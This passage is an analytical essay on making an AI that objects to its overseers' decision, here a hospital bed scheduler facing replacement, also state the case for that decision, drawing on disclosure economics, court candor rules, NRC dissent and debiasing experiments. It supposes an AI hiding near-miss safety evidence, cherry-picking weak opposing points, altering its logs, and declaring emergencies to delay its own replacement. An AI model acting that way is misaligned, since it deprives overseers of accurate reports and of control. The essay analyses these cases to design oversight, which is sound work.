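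Now suppose the AI adds that the certification is the best argument for going back. If the panel believes this, it has no reason to allow for anything stronger. It replaces its allowance of 4 with the certification's 1.25, and its estimate falls to 9%. Even if it allowed for two more unstated facts as strong as the certification, its estimate would only reach 14%. The panel has learned one more true fact, but its estimate is now further from the 44% that the full evidence supports.

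The word "best" causes the damage, because certifying a case as the best means claiming that no better one exists, which the panel cannot check. Without that word, the certification would set only a minimum, and the panel could still suspect that a stronger case exists.

Advocates sometimes include opposing points even when no rule requires them to. Dziuda (2006), in *Strategic Argumentation*, mentions an advertisement for the dBase IV database software that included its higher price and weaker error handling compared with competing products. In her model, an expert who may be honest or biased advises someone who doesn't know how many arguments exist. An honest expert reports all of them, and they rarely all point the same way, so a biased expert who reported only favourable ones would look biased. The biased expert therefore reports every favourable argument and just enough unfavourable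 ones to pass as honest.

In Dziuda's model, a fully rational listener who knows which way the expert might be biased ignores the unfavourable arguments unless the report is very balanced, because those arguments don't show how many others the expert has hidden. But the model predicts that a biased expert will exaggerate more when the listener expects honesty. A hospital that announced that its AI systems must always present the other side fairly might create that expectation.

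Competition among AI companies could make this worse. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) argues that as more people use AI, its makers have a growing incentive to invest in cues of trustworthiness over information that users can verify. A well-written paragraph in favour of the overseers could easily become one of those cues. It would be more useful to the panel if it cited the log entry behind each claim.

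### Why nobody can certify the strongest case

An AI that says it has stated the strongest case for its overseers' decision is claiming that no one could make a better one. An auditor can refute that claim by finding a single better argument. For example, if the AI's objection cited only a certification in support of the decision, and the auditor finds near-misses in the logs that support it more strongly, the objection did not comply. But an auditor who finds nothing better hasn't shown that the objection complied, because no finite search can prove that a better argument doesn't exist.

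The six-fact table doesn't show this difficulty because it is a closed list with agreed weights. Real logs are long, and some of the best arguments may depend on combining entries that look harmless separately, or on knowledge of hospitals that isn't in the logs. People can also disagree about which of two arguments is stronger. Grossman described the same problem with the example of a doctor who says "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world." Patients cannot easily verify that statement, mainly because it is too vague ("what does 'best' mean?").

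An audit can still give the panel some confidence, depending on how much of the log the auditor reads. Suppose the near-misses appear in three log entries and an auditor reads a random tenth of the log. The chance that the auditor sees none of the three is about 73%, so a clean result is weak evidence that there were no near-misses. If the auditor reads four-fifths of the log, that chance falls below 1%. A clean result from the larger audit covers only evidence that the auditor would recognise, but a hospital could reasonably act on it.

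The prospect of an audit also affects what the AI looks for. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) models a speaker who gathers evidence in secret and can then prove good news. The speaker never acquires better news than the minimum the message needs. By the same logic, an AI that only has to produce an acceptable opposing case has no reason to keep searching once it has one. If graders regularly accept the certification, the AI will have no reason to read the safety logs at all, and it can truthfully say that it knows of no better case. To prevent this, auditors would have to check how the AI searched as well as what it wrote.

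An honest AI might gain from some scrutiny. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (2026) analyses proposals made to someone who may not know enough to judge them, such as a division manager's proposals to headquarters. Up to a point, headquarters is more willing to accept proposals when it is more likely to be informed, which gives the manager more reason to look for good ones. The paper attributes this benefit to a review team that helps headquarters understand a proposal, as distinct from a rival team that develops alternatives to it. An auditor who helps the panel read the logs would be like the review team.

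In *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, Fluet and Lanzi study a court in which each party can question the other to suggest that it has withheld evidence. Without suitable safeguards, such questioning makes the court's decisions worse. Overseers who could search the AI's logs for omissions would likewise have an interest in making ordinary gaps look deliberate, so the hospital might want a neutral auditor to do the search instead.

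Grossman suggests another approach when buyers cannot verify quality. A seller who cannot prove that a car is well built can still guarantee it against breakdown, because a breakdown is easy to observe. The hospital could similarly guarantee the opposing case by having the panel reopen its decision if anyone later finds a substantially stronger argument in records the AI could have read. That would protect the hospital against some omissions, but it would change the AI's behaviour only if its developers used such failures in training or if the AI tended to avoid them for some other reason.

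### Two advocates or one

Under the requirement, one AI must serve two causes. According to a well-known argument in economics, this is a poor way to gather information, and two opposed agents will often find more. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) gave the standard version in *Advocates*. In *The Internal Organization of Government*, Tirole (1993) had already set out a simple model from their joint work.

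Suppose a government could shift its energy policy towards nuclear power, shift it towards coal, or keep its current policy. There may be evidence for each change. If the government sees evidence for only one, it makes that change. If it sees evidence for both or neither, it keeps its current policy. It cannot write a contract that pays the people who gather evidence for its quality, so it pays them based on which policy it chooses.

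An agent who looks for evidence on one side has, say, a 60% chance of finding it. If the government pays the agent for a change in either direction and nothing for the status quo, an agent who investigates only nuclear power has a 60% chance of being paid. An agent who investigates both sides is paid only if exactly one search succeeds, which happens 48% of the time. The second search takes extra effort and makes payment less likely, because it cancels out the first search's evidence more often than it makes up for the first search's failure. Tirole shows that when a search succeeds more than half the time, a single agent paid this way will never investigate both sides.

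The solution is to hire two agents and pay each only if their own side wins. If each search has the same 60% chance of success, each agent wins 24% of the time, so paying the winner a little over four times the cost of a search gives both enough incentive to search. Tirole's main example is a court, where nobody expects the defence lawyer or the prosecutor to be impartial.

This reasoning would apply to the bed scheduler if its training rewarded objections that succeed. Every good argument it found for the overseers would then reduce its reward, so the requirement would conflict with its incentives. A second AI with access to the same logs and the job of defending the decision would have a strong incentive to find the near-misses.

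The argument for using two advocates depends on paying them according to the decision. Tirole notes that if the government could pay for each piece of evidence directly, one agent would do just as well. Developers may be able to do this with an AI by rewarding it for the quality of its opposing case, whichever way the panel decides. But they would need a grader who could recognise a good case, so they would again face the problem of checking what "strongest" means.

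Advocates may also hide evidence. In Tirole's basic model, whatever an agent finds becomes public. In practice, an environment ministry might discover that pollution is expensive to curb and conceal it. Tirole suggests that the government may then keep the status quo because one side is hiding evidence and the other has found none. Something similar has happened in the hospital, where the scheduler has the near-misses as evidence and the overseers have none from the logs. A second advocate helps only if it can search for evidence independently.

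Adding advocates can also reduce the effort each one makes. In *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017) point out that *Advocates* lets the decision-maker commit in advance to paying by outcome, whereas they study experts who have no such arrangement and care only about what the decision-maker ends up believing. In that setting, one expert's research tends to replace another's. As *Advisors with Hidden Motives* (2021) explains, a decision-maker may then do better with one biased expert than with several, even if the others have the opposite bias, because each relies on the others to do the work. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) show in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that additional experts can leave the decision-maker worse off when disclosing evidence is costly.

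It is unclear how far these results apply to AI systems, which don't get tired or resent unpaid work, although computing time still costs money. Two copies of the same model might also miss the same things. Researchers have begun to test directly whether judges do better with two opposed AIs than with one.

### What the requirement would cost

Most of the delay would come from people rather than from the AI. The panel has to read the opposing case, an auditor may have to check it, and under Rapoport's procedure the overseers have to approve it. A second advocate adds more delay if the two take turns. Beniers and colleagues find that taking turns reduces the rewards needed to motivate advocates, because the decision-maker can set the second one's reward after seeing what the first has found. However, it also makes the decision slower or the search less thorough.

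Length is a problem because readers have limited attention. In another version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst of those. A panel with time for only three facts would get (d), (e) and (f) from a self-interested AI. If the opposing case had to fit into the same space, the AI would have to drop one of its own points, and the obvious choice is the weakest, the staff's preference. With the near-misses in its place, the panel would reach 29%, which is much closer to the full-evidence figure than 7% is.

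The panel would reach exactly 44% if it saw only two facts, the best from each side. That is a coincidence, because the remaining facts in this example happen to cancel out. But it suggests that a hospital worried about length should limit the AI's own arguments as well as the opposing ones, since a document with one strong argument against three is still lopsided.

The most serious harm from this requirement may be that the AI never makes some valid objections. Rappoport lists the burden of disclosure among the standard reasons why unravelling fails. When disclosure is burdensome, a speaker whose evidence would make only a modest difference may stay silent. The AI would probably stop objecting to small mistakes first.

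Overseers could also use the requirement to block objections they dislike. Nobody can prove that an opposing case is the strongest one, so a determined manager can usually find a slightly better argument for their own decision and complain that the objection left it out. If that were enough to throw out the objection, the requirement would protect the people it is supposed to hold to account. It would be safer for the panel to add the missing argument and still consider the objection.

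The usual answer to worries about delay is to exempt urgent warnings. Suppose the previous version of the scheduler has a fault that puts infectious patients in shared rooms, and the hospital plans to switch back to it at midnight. The AI should report the fault immediately, without first getting its summary of the overseers' reasons approved.

However, someone has to decide which objections are urgent enough to be exempt. If the AI decides, it can avoid the requirement by calling every objection a warning. The hospital could reduce this incentive by accepting the warning at once and requiring the opposing case within a day. It should also be careful about letting a warning automatically suspend the decision, which here is to replace the AI. An AI that could postpone its own replacement by declaring an emergency would have a good deal of control over its overseers. The panel could instead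 read the warning immediately and decide for itself whether to wait.

This would deal with most of the harm from delay. It would not help with minor, non-urgent objections that the AI might drop because they don't justify the effort of writing a full opposing case. For those, the hospital could ask for much less, such as the most important fact in favour of the decision and the log entry it came from.

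## Comparable duties on human advocates and dissenters

Courts and some public bodies already require people to present material that hurts their own case. Lawyers and officials have worked under these rules for decades, and judges and auditors have recorded some of the results.

### Lawyers and published law

The American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct bind lawyers in the states that adopt them. Under the version of Rule 3.3 in Kansas Courts' *Rule 3.3 Candor Toward the Tribunal*, a lawyer who knows of binding legal authority, such as a precedent, that is "directly adverse" to the client must tell the judge about it if the other side has not. ABA Journal's *Lawyers have a duty to disclose adverse legal authority* says this may seem counterintuitive, since clients expect lawyers to fight for them. The lawyer can still argue that the precedent doesn't apply.

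This duty, Rule 3.3(a)(2), is fairly easy to check. Courts publish their precedents, so the judge or the opponent can find one the lawyer left out. Courts and state disciplinary bodies can then punish the lawyer. Proving a breach is harder because the lawyer must have known about the precedent, and a lawyer who never looked for it has not knowingly hidden it.

The duty also covers only law. In an ordinary case, lawyers don't have to volunteer damaging facts, because the system relies on the opponent to present them. Under a rule like this, the bed scheduler would have to mention a hospital regulation that supported the overseers' decision but could leave out the near-misses.

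### Hearings where the other side is absent

Sometimes a judge hears only one side, usually because the matter is urgent or because warning the other side would defeat the purpose. *Candor in Ex Parte Proceedings* points out that the judge then depends entirely on one lawyer for the facts. Rule 3.3(d) therefore requires that lawyer to disclose all known material facts the judge needs to make an informed decision, including those that hurt the lawyer's case. The hospital panel is in the same position, and a similar rule would plainly cover the near-misses.

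A lawyer can break Rule 3.3(d) through carelessness, and there is some authority that failing to investigate properly before making a claim is also a breach. This matters because, as disclosure theory predicts, an advocate who can use ignorance as an excuse has less reason to investigate. Under such a rule, the bed scheduler could not defend itself by saying it had never opened its safety logs.

Under North Dakota's version of Rule 3.3, a lawyer's duty to disclose adverse law lasts until the court decides the issue, unless the lawyer withdraws first. A hospital could apply a similar duty to facts, so that an AI that discovered near-misses after filing its objection would have to tell the panel.

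English courts impose a duty of "full and frank disclosure" on anyone who applies for an order without notifying the other side. Many of these applications are for freezing orders, which stop people from moving their assets out of reach before a trial. Mondaq's *Without notice applications* identifies Brink's Mat v Elcombe, a Court of Appeal decision reported in 1988, as the most notable statement of the principles. Applicants must make proper inquiries before applying and disclose any material facts those inquiries would have revealed. The court decides which facts are material, regardless of the applicant's view.

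DKLM's *Freezing Order Discharged Due to Lack of Full and Frank Disclosure* stresses that applicants also need to consider what the defendants would say if they were in the room. This is close to requiring an opposing case. In the hospital example, this duty alone would produce only the overseers' stated reasons, but the duty to disclose material facts would cover the near-misses.

### How English courts catch and punish omissions

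The respondent, who is absent when the judge makes the order, does much of the checking afterwards. The applicant has to serve the order on the respondent, who can then look for anything the applicant left out and ask the court to discharge (cancel) the order.

That happened in a dispute over the Slush Puppie trademarks. J&J Snack Foods and ICEE obtained a worldwide freezing order against Ralph Peters & Sons and its director, and an order to access and copy their records. The freezing order froze £20 million, according to Kingsley Napley (2025), although the alleged infringer was a subsidiary that the claimants had not sued. Lewis Silkin's *High Court discharges freezing and imaging orders* (2025) reports that the court discharged both orders because the claimants had not made full and frank disclosure. The court also refused to grant the freezing order again.

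Another 2025 case, Apollo XI v Nexedge, concerned a $10 million loan and depended partly on a recording. The court found that it would not have granted the freezing order if Apollo had fairly presented the recording's contents and how it was obtained. It discharged the order and made Apollo pay indemnity costs, a higher rate that courts use in response to bad conduct. Macfarlanes' *Lost in transcription* describes the audio evidence as incomplete and presents the case as a reminder that lawyers must verify what their clients allege.

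Courts can also penalise exaggeration. In *Hamza Lakhany v Danyaal Hasan*, High Court judge Walden-Smith (2025) discharged a worldwide freezing order in a dispute over a debt of about £1 million. According to Exploring Offshore Litigation's *English High Court considers tests for worldwide freezers* (2026), the applicant had presented a general suspicion that the defendant would move his assets as a "real risk". Giannouris and colleagues found similarly slanted wording in AI summaries, and a checklist of facts would miss it. The defendant could challenge the applicant's wording because he was in court by then, but the order had already stood for almost five months.

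An applicant who breaches the duty of full and frank disclosure doesn't always lose the order. Solicitors Journal's *High Court continues $3.9m proprietary injunction in Ciright v Centili* reports a 2026 case in which a judge kept an injunction over about $3.9 million in place despite finding that the technology company Ciright had not made full disclosure. Farrer & Co's *Full and frank disclosure* explains that when the flaws are minor and the case is strong, judges may keep the order and punish the applicant through costs.

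A hospital panel would need similar discretion to hear an incomplete objection, so that overseers could not defeat a sound warning by finding one missing fact. But if the panel ignored omissions, the AI could leave things out freely. An AI can't pay costs, but the panel could record the omission, hear the objection anyway and audit that system's later objections more closely.

Applicants for these orders also usually promise to compensate the other side if the court later decides that the order was unjustified and caused a loss. The promise works much like Grossman's warranty, because it is riskier for applicants who know of a serious weakness in their case.

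Courts may also ask whether the other side needed to be absent. Sinclair Pharmaceuticals obtained an order without notice against its former general counsel, Jayne Burrell, who had made a formal grievance and "speak-up" complaint before the company made her redundant. According to Old Square Chambers' *High Court hands down judgment in the case of Sinclair Pharmaceuticals Limited*, the judge found no need for secrecy because everything Sinclair knew about the alleged wrongdoing had come from Burrell's solicitors. Legal Futures' *Lawyers criticised for injunction application against general counsel* reports that Sinclair had also failed to present its case in the required "fair and even-handed manner". The judge set the order aside.

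By that standard, the hospital would need a good reason to let its panel read only the AI's objection. Inviting the overseers to reply would take little effort and would bring out their two reasons even if the AI had omitted them, but it would not bring out the near-misses.

### How often lawyers break these duties

It is hard to say how often lawyers leave out what they should disclose. *Persuasion Through Candor* says that lawyers misstate the law "with alarming frequency", for example by citing reversed decisions or replacing key words in a quotation with an ellipsis. That is an impression, though, and its examples involve misstating authorities rather than omitting them.

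The English cases show that breaches happen even when applicants risk losing their orders and know that the other side will see them. They can't show how common breaches are, because the law reports leave out any breach that the respondent never notices, can't afford to challenge or doesn't pursue to judgment. Respondents also have a reason to allege omissions that don't matter, since they may get their assets back.

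### Dissent at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lets employees and contractors formally dispute an established agency position by filing a "differing professional opinion". In a management directive, the NRC (2023) requires filers to summarise the position they disagree with and say when the agency adopted it and where to find it, including a document number if there is one. They must also explain how their own view differs, what could happen if the agency doesn't adopt their view, and what the alternatives are.

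The directive is a weaker version of the proposed requirement. It asks for a summary of the agency's position, but not for the best argument for it or even the agency's reasons. A bed scheduler could comply by writing that the overseers had decided to return to the previous version and citing the memo that announced the decision.

A program manager screens each submission, and a panel, normally of three people, can easily check the summary against the document it cites. If the manager does not accept a submission, they must explain why and suggest other ways to raise the concern, so a poor summary may delay the dissenter but does not stop them from pursuing it.

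The NRC takes more care to ensure that the panel understands the dissenter. The panel writes its own summary of the dissenter's concerns and sends it to the dissenter for comment and agreement. This is Rapoport's first step, except that the institution has to satisfy the dissenter. If the dissenter doesn't respond within ten business days, the panel can proceed. A similar deadline in the hospital would stop overseers from blocking an objection by never responding to the AI's summary of their case, but not by repeatedly rejecting it.

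NRC's *DPO Case File for DPO-2017-005* shows a dissenter doing more than the directive requires. In 2017, an employee in one of the agency's regional offices objected to its decision to keep adding paper copies of licensing documents to a file room. According to the panel, the employee listed the decision's three grounds: watermarks could make scanned text unreadable, inaccurate labelling made some electronic files hard to find, and staff were used to paper. The employee replied that nobody had tried to fix the first two problems and that paper was no use to people working from home, but conceded that the office should keep some older paper records until someone had digitised them.

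That would probably pass as a fair opposing case, but it was incomplete. The panel interviewed managers and staff and found another problem, the difficulty of searching the electronic system, which it described as new. It concluded that the employee had a valid point but that the office's gradual approach was reasonable. A dissenter who shows no sign of bad faith can restate every official reason and still miss an argument for the decision. The panel could find this one because it could ask the people who used the files every day.

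### What the NRC's reviews found

Reviews of the NRC's dissent process have focused on delay, independence and fear. They offer little evidence on whether summarising the agency's position makes dissents less one-sided.

The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Review of NRC's Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2000) reports interviews with 27 employees who had experience of the process. Of the 21 who gave an opinion, 11 thought the process was ineffective, and only nine of the 27 believed that the agency had directly addressed their issue. One dissent had been open for about nine years. A former employee complained that a panel member who had to check disputed calculations had done the originals himself. Even so, 18 of the 27 said they would use the process again.

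The complaint about the calculations applies directly to the case an AI must make for a decision it objects to. If the overseers who made the decision also judge whether the AI has argued for it fairly, they are judging a defense of their own work.

Dissenters and decision-makers also want different things from the process. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), an internal review, collected more than 400 concerns. People who had filed dissents mostly worried about whether the process worked, while those who ruled on them mostly worried about how much time it took. Harrison called this difference the project's biggest challenge. Both groups would have reason to dislike a long opposing case, since dissenters would have to write it and decision-makers to read it.

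Fear of retaliation is a further obstacle. An internal study released in NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018) found that perceptions of reprisal may discourage employees from raising concerns, although its data did not establish that reprisal was pervasive. Lochbaum's *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (2018) was more critical, citing 2015 survey results in which only 68% of employees said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation. Asking more of employees who already fear retaliation could silence some of them. Senior NRC managers seem to have recognized this risk, because they told Harrison that the agency should not make it harder to file a dissent.

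An AI has no career to protect, but the extra burden could silence a deferential model too.

Former NRC officials at a workshop reported by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) valued the agency's dissent process but wanted faster decisions. The NRC announced a faster version in March 2026. According to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), employees use the agency's two formal dissent procedures at most about ten times a year. The NRC had aimed to resolve differing professional opinions within 135 business days, and now aims for 11 to 21. It ranks each dissent by its importance for safety, puts more effort into the serious ones and checks whether it has already dealt with the issue.

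This kind of triage would matter even more for AI systems, which could file ten objections in a morning. Under the 2023 directive, dissenters rate the urgency and safety significance of their own concern, but a team of experts can give a second opinion. The bed scheduler could likewise label an objection urgent without having the final say.

### The State Department's Dissent Channel

The US State Department's Dissent Channel lets employees send disagreements about foreign policy to senior officials. *Dissent Channel* (1998) promises them "serious, high-level review and response". Under the department's manual, dissenters should also show some fairness. Staff at overseas posts who cannot agree with a report "after carefully weighing all views" may submit a dissenting statement without fear of pressure or penalty. But nobody can see whether a diplomat has weighed all views, and the passage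 doesn't require evidence of it.

The Dissent Channel's main obligations fall on the State Department. When the department issued its first instructions in 1971, the head of the Open Forum, a staff group, objected that the instructions did not require anyone to act on a dissent. The department formally created the channel the following year and made its Policy Planning Staff responsible for acting on the messages, according to *The State Department Dissent Channel*, a history from AFSA, the diplomats' professional association.

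Outsiders can't easily tell how fair the messages are. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"* notes that employees seem to send only a few each year and that the messages' sensitivity makes them hard to track. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2023), recent dissents have led to new policies and changes to existing ones. The department therefore gets some value from dissents without making dissenters argue the other side, but its senior officials can also consult embassies, intelligence reports and other staff, while the hospital panel has only one document.

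### Official devil's advocates

An organisation can also assign someone else to argue the other side. In October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel by surprise. Israel's military intelligence service had judged war unlikely despite many warning signs, and it later set up a small unit to argue against its prevailing assessments. The unit is often called Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase meaning roughly "the opposite is more likely". Yosef Kuperwasser, who had headed the service's research division, wrote in 2007 that the unit's officers were experienced and respected, and that it sent its papers directly to senior decision-makers.

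Kuperwasser was describing his own service, and high-level access does not guarantee influence. The unit did not prevent a second great surprise, Hamas's attack in October 2023. That failure doesn't prove the unit was useless, because any mistakes it prevented would be much harder to see. But the unit can only make its argument, and decision-makers can reject it.

The best-known account of a devil's advocate becoming routine is by James Thomson, a former White House official, who wrote in 1968 about George Ball, a senior diplomat who doubted the Vietnam War. Ball's colleagues encouraged him to act as their in-house devil's advocate and asked him to speak from time to time. They felt that they had given the case against escalation a fair hearing, and the escalation continued. Ball meant his objections, but the role made them easier to discount.

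If every AI objection had to include the case for the overseers' decision, that case could also become a formality. A panel that had read 50 such objections might start skipping to the AI's own argument while still feeling that it had heard both sides.

### What the hospital's overseers could check

| Duty | Who checks | Against what | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 3.3(a)(2), adverse law | The judge and the opponent | Published law | Professional discipline |
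| Rule 3.3(d), all material facts | The absent party, if it finds out | Its own knowledge and documents | Professional discipline |
| Full and frank disclosure | The respondent, then a judge | The applicant's papers and the respondent's own knowledge | Loss of the order, costs or neither |
| NRC summary of the agency's position | A program manager and a panel | The document that records the position | The agency may not accept the dissent |
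| Dissent Channel, weighing all views | Nobody | Nothing | None |
| Israeli devil's advocate unit | Its superiors | Their own judgement | None specific to a weak argument |
| AI that objects in the hospital | The panel and the overseers | The AI's logs, if they can read them | Rejection, retraining or replacement |

The court duties are the strictest, and they work best when someone can later find what was left out. A precedent stays in the law reports whether or not a lawyer cites it. A respondent knows their own business and has a strong reason to correct the applicant's account of it. When an omission is discovered, the lawyer and client responsible can lose something they value.

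The hospital's overseers can penalize an omission by asking the panel to reject the objection, or by having the system retrained or replaced. But a sanction only discourages omissions that somebody might discover. It is even weaker in this case because the overseers have already decided to replace the current version, so threatening to replace it adds nothing.

They could also appear before the panel later, as a respondent does, but they would not be informed opponents, because they don't know about the near-misses.

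The near-misses are recorded in the logs, but the logs are only useful if people can search them without the AI's help. The hospital could store a copy that the AI cannot alter, give an auditor time to read it, and require the AI to cite a log entry for each factual claim, much as the NRC asks for document numbers. The overseers could then learn about the near-misses and challenge an objection that left them out. If only the AI can read the logs, or if it chooses what goes into them, the overseers cannot know when to apply the sanction.

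## Experiments on people told to argue or consider the other side

For decades, psychologists have told some participants to consider, write or speak for a view they reject, and compared them with participants given a different instruction or none. Court cases show how people break a duty of fairness, but not what the duty changes, because they lack a comparison group of similar people without it.

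Telling people to argue the other side could change their own minds, and it could inform whoever listens. The hospital panel mainly needs to be informed. But a change in the bed scheduler's own view would matter too, because working through its overseers' case might lead it to drop a bad objection or lose confidence in a good one. Many experiments measure only one of these effects, and it is easy to mistake their results for evidence about the other.

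### Considering the opposite

People tend to accept new evidence more readily when it supports what they already believe, and to test their impressions of other people by looking for confirmation. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) attributed both biases to a failure to consider possibilities at odds with one's current belief. They ran two experiments with 150 participants, one on social issues and one on impressions of personality. They prompted some participants to consider the opposite, either with an explicit instruction or with materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable, and told others to be as fair and unbiased as possible. In both experiments, considering the opposite reduced the bias more than telling people to be fair did.

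The result suggests wording a rule for AI objections as "State what would make the overseers right," which is closer to the stronger instruction. "Present a balanced objection" resembles the weaker one, as does the State Department's request that diplomats carefully weigh all views. The materials may matter as much as the instruction. If the hospital's objection form had a space for safety incidents, the scheduler would have to consider them even if it would not have thought of them itself.

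Other researchers have used the technique against anchoring, the tendency of an initial figure to pull later estimates towards it. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer gave experts an anchor value in a real-world setting and found that it influenced them less if they listed arguments against it. A more recent experiment, reported in *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, had weaker results. Among participants who had seen a high anchor, those who considered the opposite rated a supplier's costs about a third of a standard deviation lower than those who didn't. They also put their chance of using the supplier again at 68%, compared with 74% in the other group. Ratings of the supplier's service barely differed between the groups. The cost and reuse results are fragile, because they pass the usual threshold for significance only on a one-sided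 test, which assumes in advance that the technique cannot backfire.

It is also unclear why the technique works. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* describes two possible explanations. People who think of a second possibility may settle on an answer between the two, or they may feel less certain and move to the middle of the scale.

Either habit would help someone whose first judgement was too extreme but hurt someone whose first judgement was right. Suppose the scheduler warns that the previous version puts infectious patients in shared rooms. The best case for switching back to that version may be very weak, and an AI that compromised between the two sides would give the panel too mild a warning about a serious danger. Experiments that start with a biased judgement cannot detect this harm, because any move towards the middle counts as an improvement.

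### Arguing for a side one rejects

In role reversal, as in Rapoport's procedure, each person speaks for the other side, whereas considering the opposite can be a private exercise. Morton Deutsch, David Johnson and others, mostly in the late 1960s and 1970s, tested whether role reversal helped people understand an opponent's position, change the opponent's mind or reach an agreement. The results depended on the issue and the situation, so these experiments don't support a general claim that stating the other side's case helps people reach agreement.

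The hospital cares most about whether a third person who hears the statement makes a better decision, and none of these experiments measured that.

*The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2025) reports an experiment with 203 students at an American university. Each student held a view on a divisive issue such as abortion, student debt relief or mask mandates. The researchers randomly assigned them to argue for their own side or the opposite one. Most of the students (153) prepared for 25 minutes and then debated a partner by anonymous text chat for another 25. The other 50 wrote a statement alone. To win the main bonus, a student had to persuade judges and convince them that the view was sincere.

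Before the exercise, straight afterwards and typically one to four weeks later, the researchers measured each student's stance on a five-point scale and their warmth towards people on whichever side of the issue they liked less. The table gives the average changes, with positive numbers meaning a move away from the student's original stance or warmer feelings. The changes in warmth appear to be in standard deviations, although the paper describes a scale from 0 to 100.

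| Task | Students | Stance, straight after | Stance, at follow-up | Warmth, straight after | Warmth, at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote for own side | 25 | 0.12 | −0.06 | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| Wrote for opposite side | 25 | 0.91* | 0.73* | 0.45* | −0.15 |
| Debated for own side | 78 | 0.18* | 0.29* | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Debated for opposite side | 75 | 0.61* | 0.50* | 0.26* | 0.37* |

\* The 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

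Writing for the opposite side moved students by almost a full point on the five-point scale, and most of that shift remained at follow-up. The fairest test of the instruction compares these students with those who wrote for their own side. The gap between the two groups was 0.79 points both immediately afterwards and at follow-up. Among debaters, the gap shrank from 0.42 to 0.21, which could be chance. The writers therefore provide the best evidence that the instruction has a lasting effect on stance, but only 13 of those who wrote for the opposite side and 14 of those who wrote for their own answered the final survey.

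Gamba and colleagues emphasise a different result, that the gain in warmth lasted after debate but faded after writing. But when they compared the two opposite-side groups directly at follow-up, the difference was 0.51 in favour of debate, with a confidence interval from −0.16 to 1.18, so debate may have had no advantage. They also did not randomise who debated and who wrote. They ran the debates first, then the writing sessions in autumn 2024, around the time of a US presidential election.

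For the hospital, the change in stance matters more than the change in warmth, because it suggests that people who argue for a position they reject often move towards it, at least for a while. The experiment can't show whether they should have moved, since it had no right answers and any move towards the other side counted as improvement, whatever the merits of the issue.

### Changing the arguer and informing the listener

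The same experiment gives some reason to think that the quality of an argument is a poor guide to how much the arguer's mind changed. Students whom judges picked for the best argument, or thought were sincere believers, did not reliably change their views more than the others. Students whom judges picked on both measures changed slightly less immediately afterwards, but this difference could be due to chance once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. So a hospital panel that reads a convincing case for the overseers' decision cannot infer that its author took the case seriously.

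*Devil's advocate or advocate of oneself* (2001) also found that how much people persuaded themselves could vary when their arguments did not. In its two studies, people argued for positions with majority or minority support. Those who argued against their own view persuaded themselves more when a minority supported the position they were defending, while those who argued for their own view persuaded themselves more when a majority supported it. The number and nature of the arguments did not differ, so a reader would have received much the same information in every case.

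Gamba and colleagues' experiment also allows a rough comparison between arguing a case and hearing it. The researchers paired students who shared a view and had one defend it while the other attacked it. The student who attacked the view moved 0.61 points away from it, while the one who heard the attack moved only 0.18. Having to defend the view probably limited the listener's change, so a panel member, who has no such task, might move further. Still, measuring only the student who made the argument would have greatly overestimated its effect on the student who heard it.

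In other settings, people benefit from arguments they did not have to produce. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* describes a technique called counter-speech, for people who have just learned that a study they read was invented. They receive three arguments for the opposite hypothesis and are asked to think about these and look for others. According to *Enhancing misinformation correction*, counter-speech works better than an older technique in which people explain both possibilities for themselves before they read the claim. The two techniques also differ in timing, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of receiving arguments. But the result fits the hospital case, where the panel cannot work out the near-misses for itself.

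The requirement could therefore succeed without changing the AI's mind. If the scheduler reported the near-misses but still thought the overseers were wrong, the panel would have the facts it needed to disagree with the scheduler. The requirement could also fail even if the scheduler became less confident, because a more modest objection that left out the near-misses would be just as incomplete.

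### What instructions do to the text

Wolfe and Britt, in *The locus of the myside bias in written argumentation*, studied essay writers' tendency to leave out the other side. In their first experiment, 86 people had to argue either for or against the side they preferred. The researchers told some to do balanced research and put no restriction on the others. Those told to do balanced research used significantly more information from the other side.

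The bias showed up in the notes people took rather than in how they searched, which suggests that some writers found opposing information but left it out of their notes. An auditor at the hospital would therefore learn little from an access record showing that the scheduler had opened its safety logs, and more from comparing what it opened with what it put in its objection.

A writer who must include the other side can choose the points that are easiest to answer, so including more opposing information doesn't necessarily make the opposing case stronger. In the hospital case, a researcher who only counted opposing facts would give the same credit to an objection that mentions the certification as to one that mentions the near-misses, although the near-misses are much stronger evidence.

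Writers' tasks may also affect which arguments they choose. In Gamba and colleagues' experiment, the students who argued for the opposite side earned more if they did it well, and they did not have to refute themselves afterwards. The bed scheduler would have to state the overseers' case and then argue against it in the same document. Every strong argument it included would make the overseers' case harder to argue against, so the students' arguments may be a poor guide to what it would write.

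A better test of the requirement would start with a file of evidence. Independent raters would rank the arguments for each side before any writer saw the instructions. Researchers could then check whether writers who had to give an opposing case used the highest-ranked arguments, picked ones that were easy to rebut, or mentioned the good ones only in a subordinate clause. They could also test whether "give the strongest argument against your view" works better than "include an argument against your view". Results from experiments that told people to consider the opposite suggest that such differences in wording matter.

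### Devil's advocates and real dissenters

Researchers have mostly studied how devil's advocates affect the group that listens. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of this research found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who were not. Valacich and Schwenk write in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* that past research on groups also favoured both devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry, in which people debate a plan against a counter-plan, over relying on expert advice without any built-in conflict.

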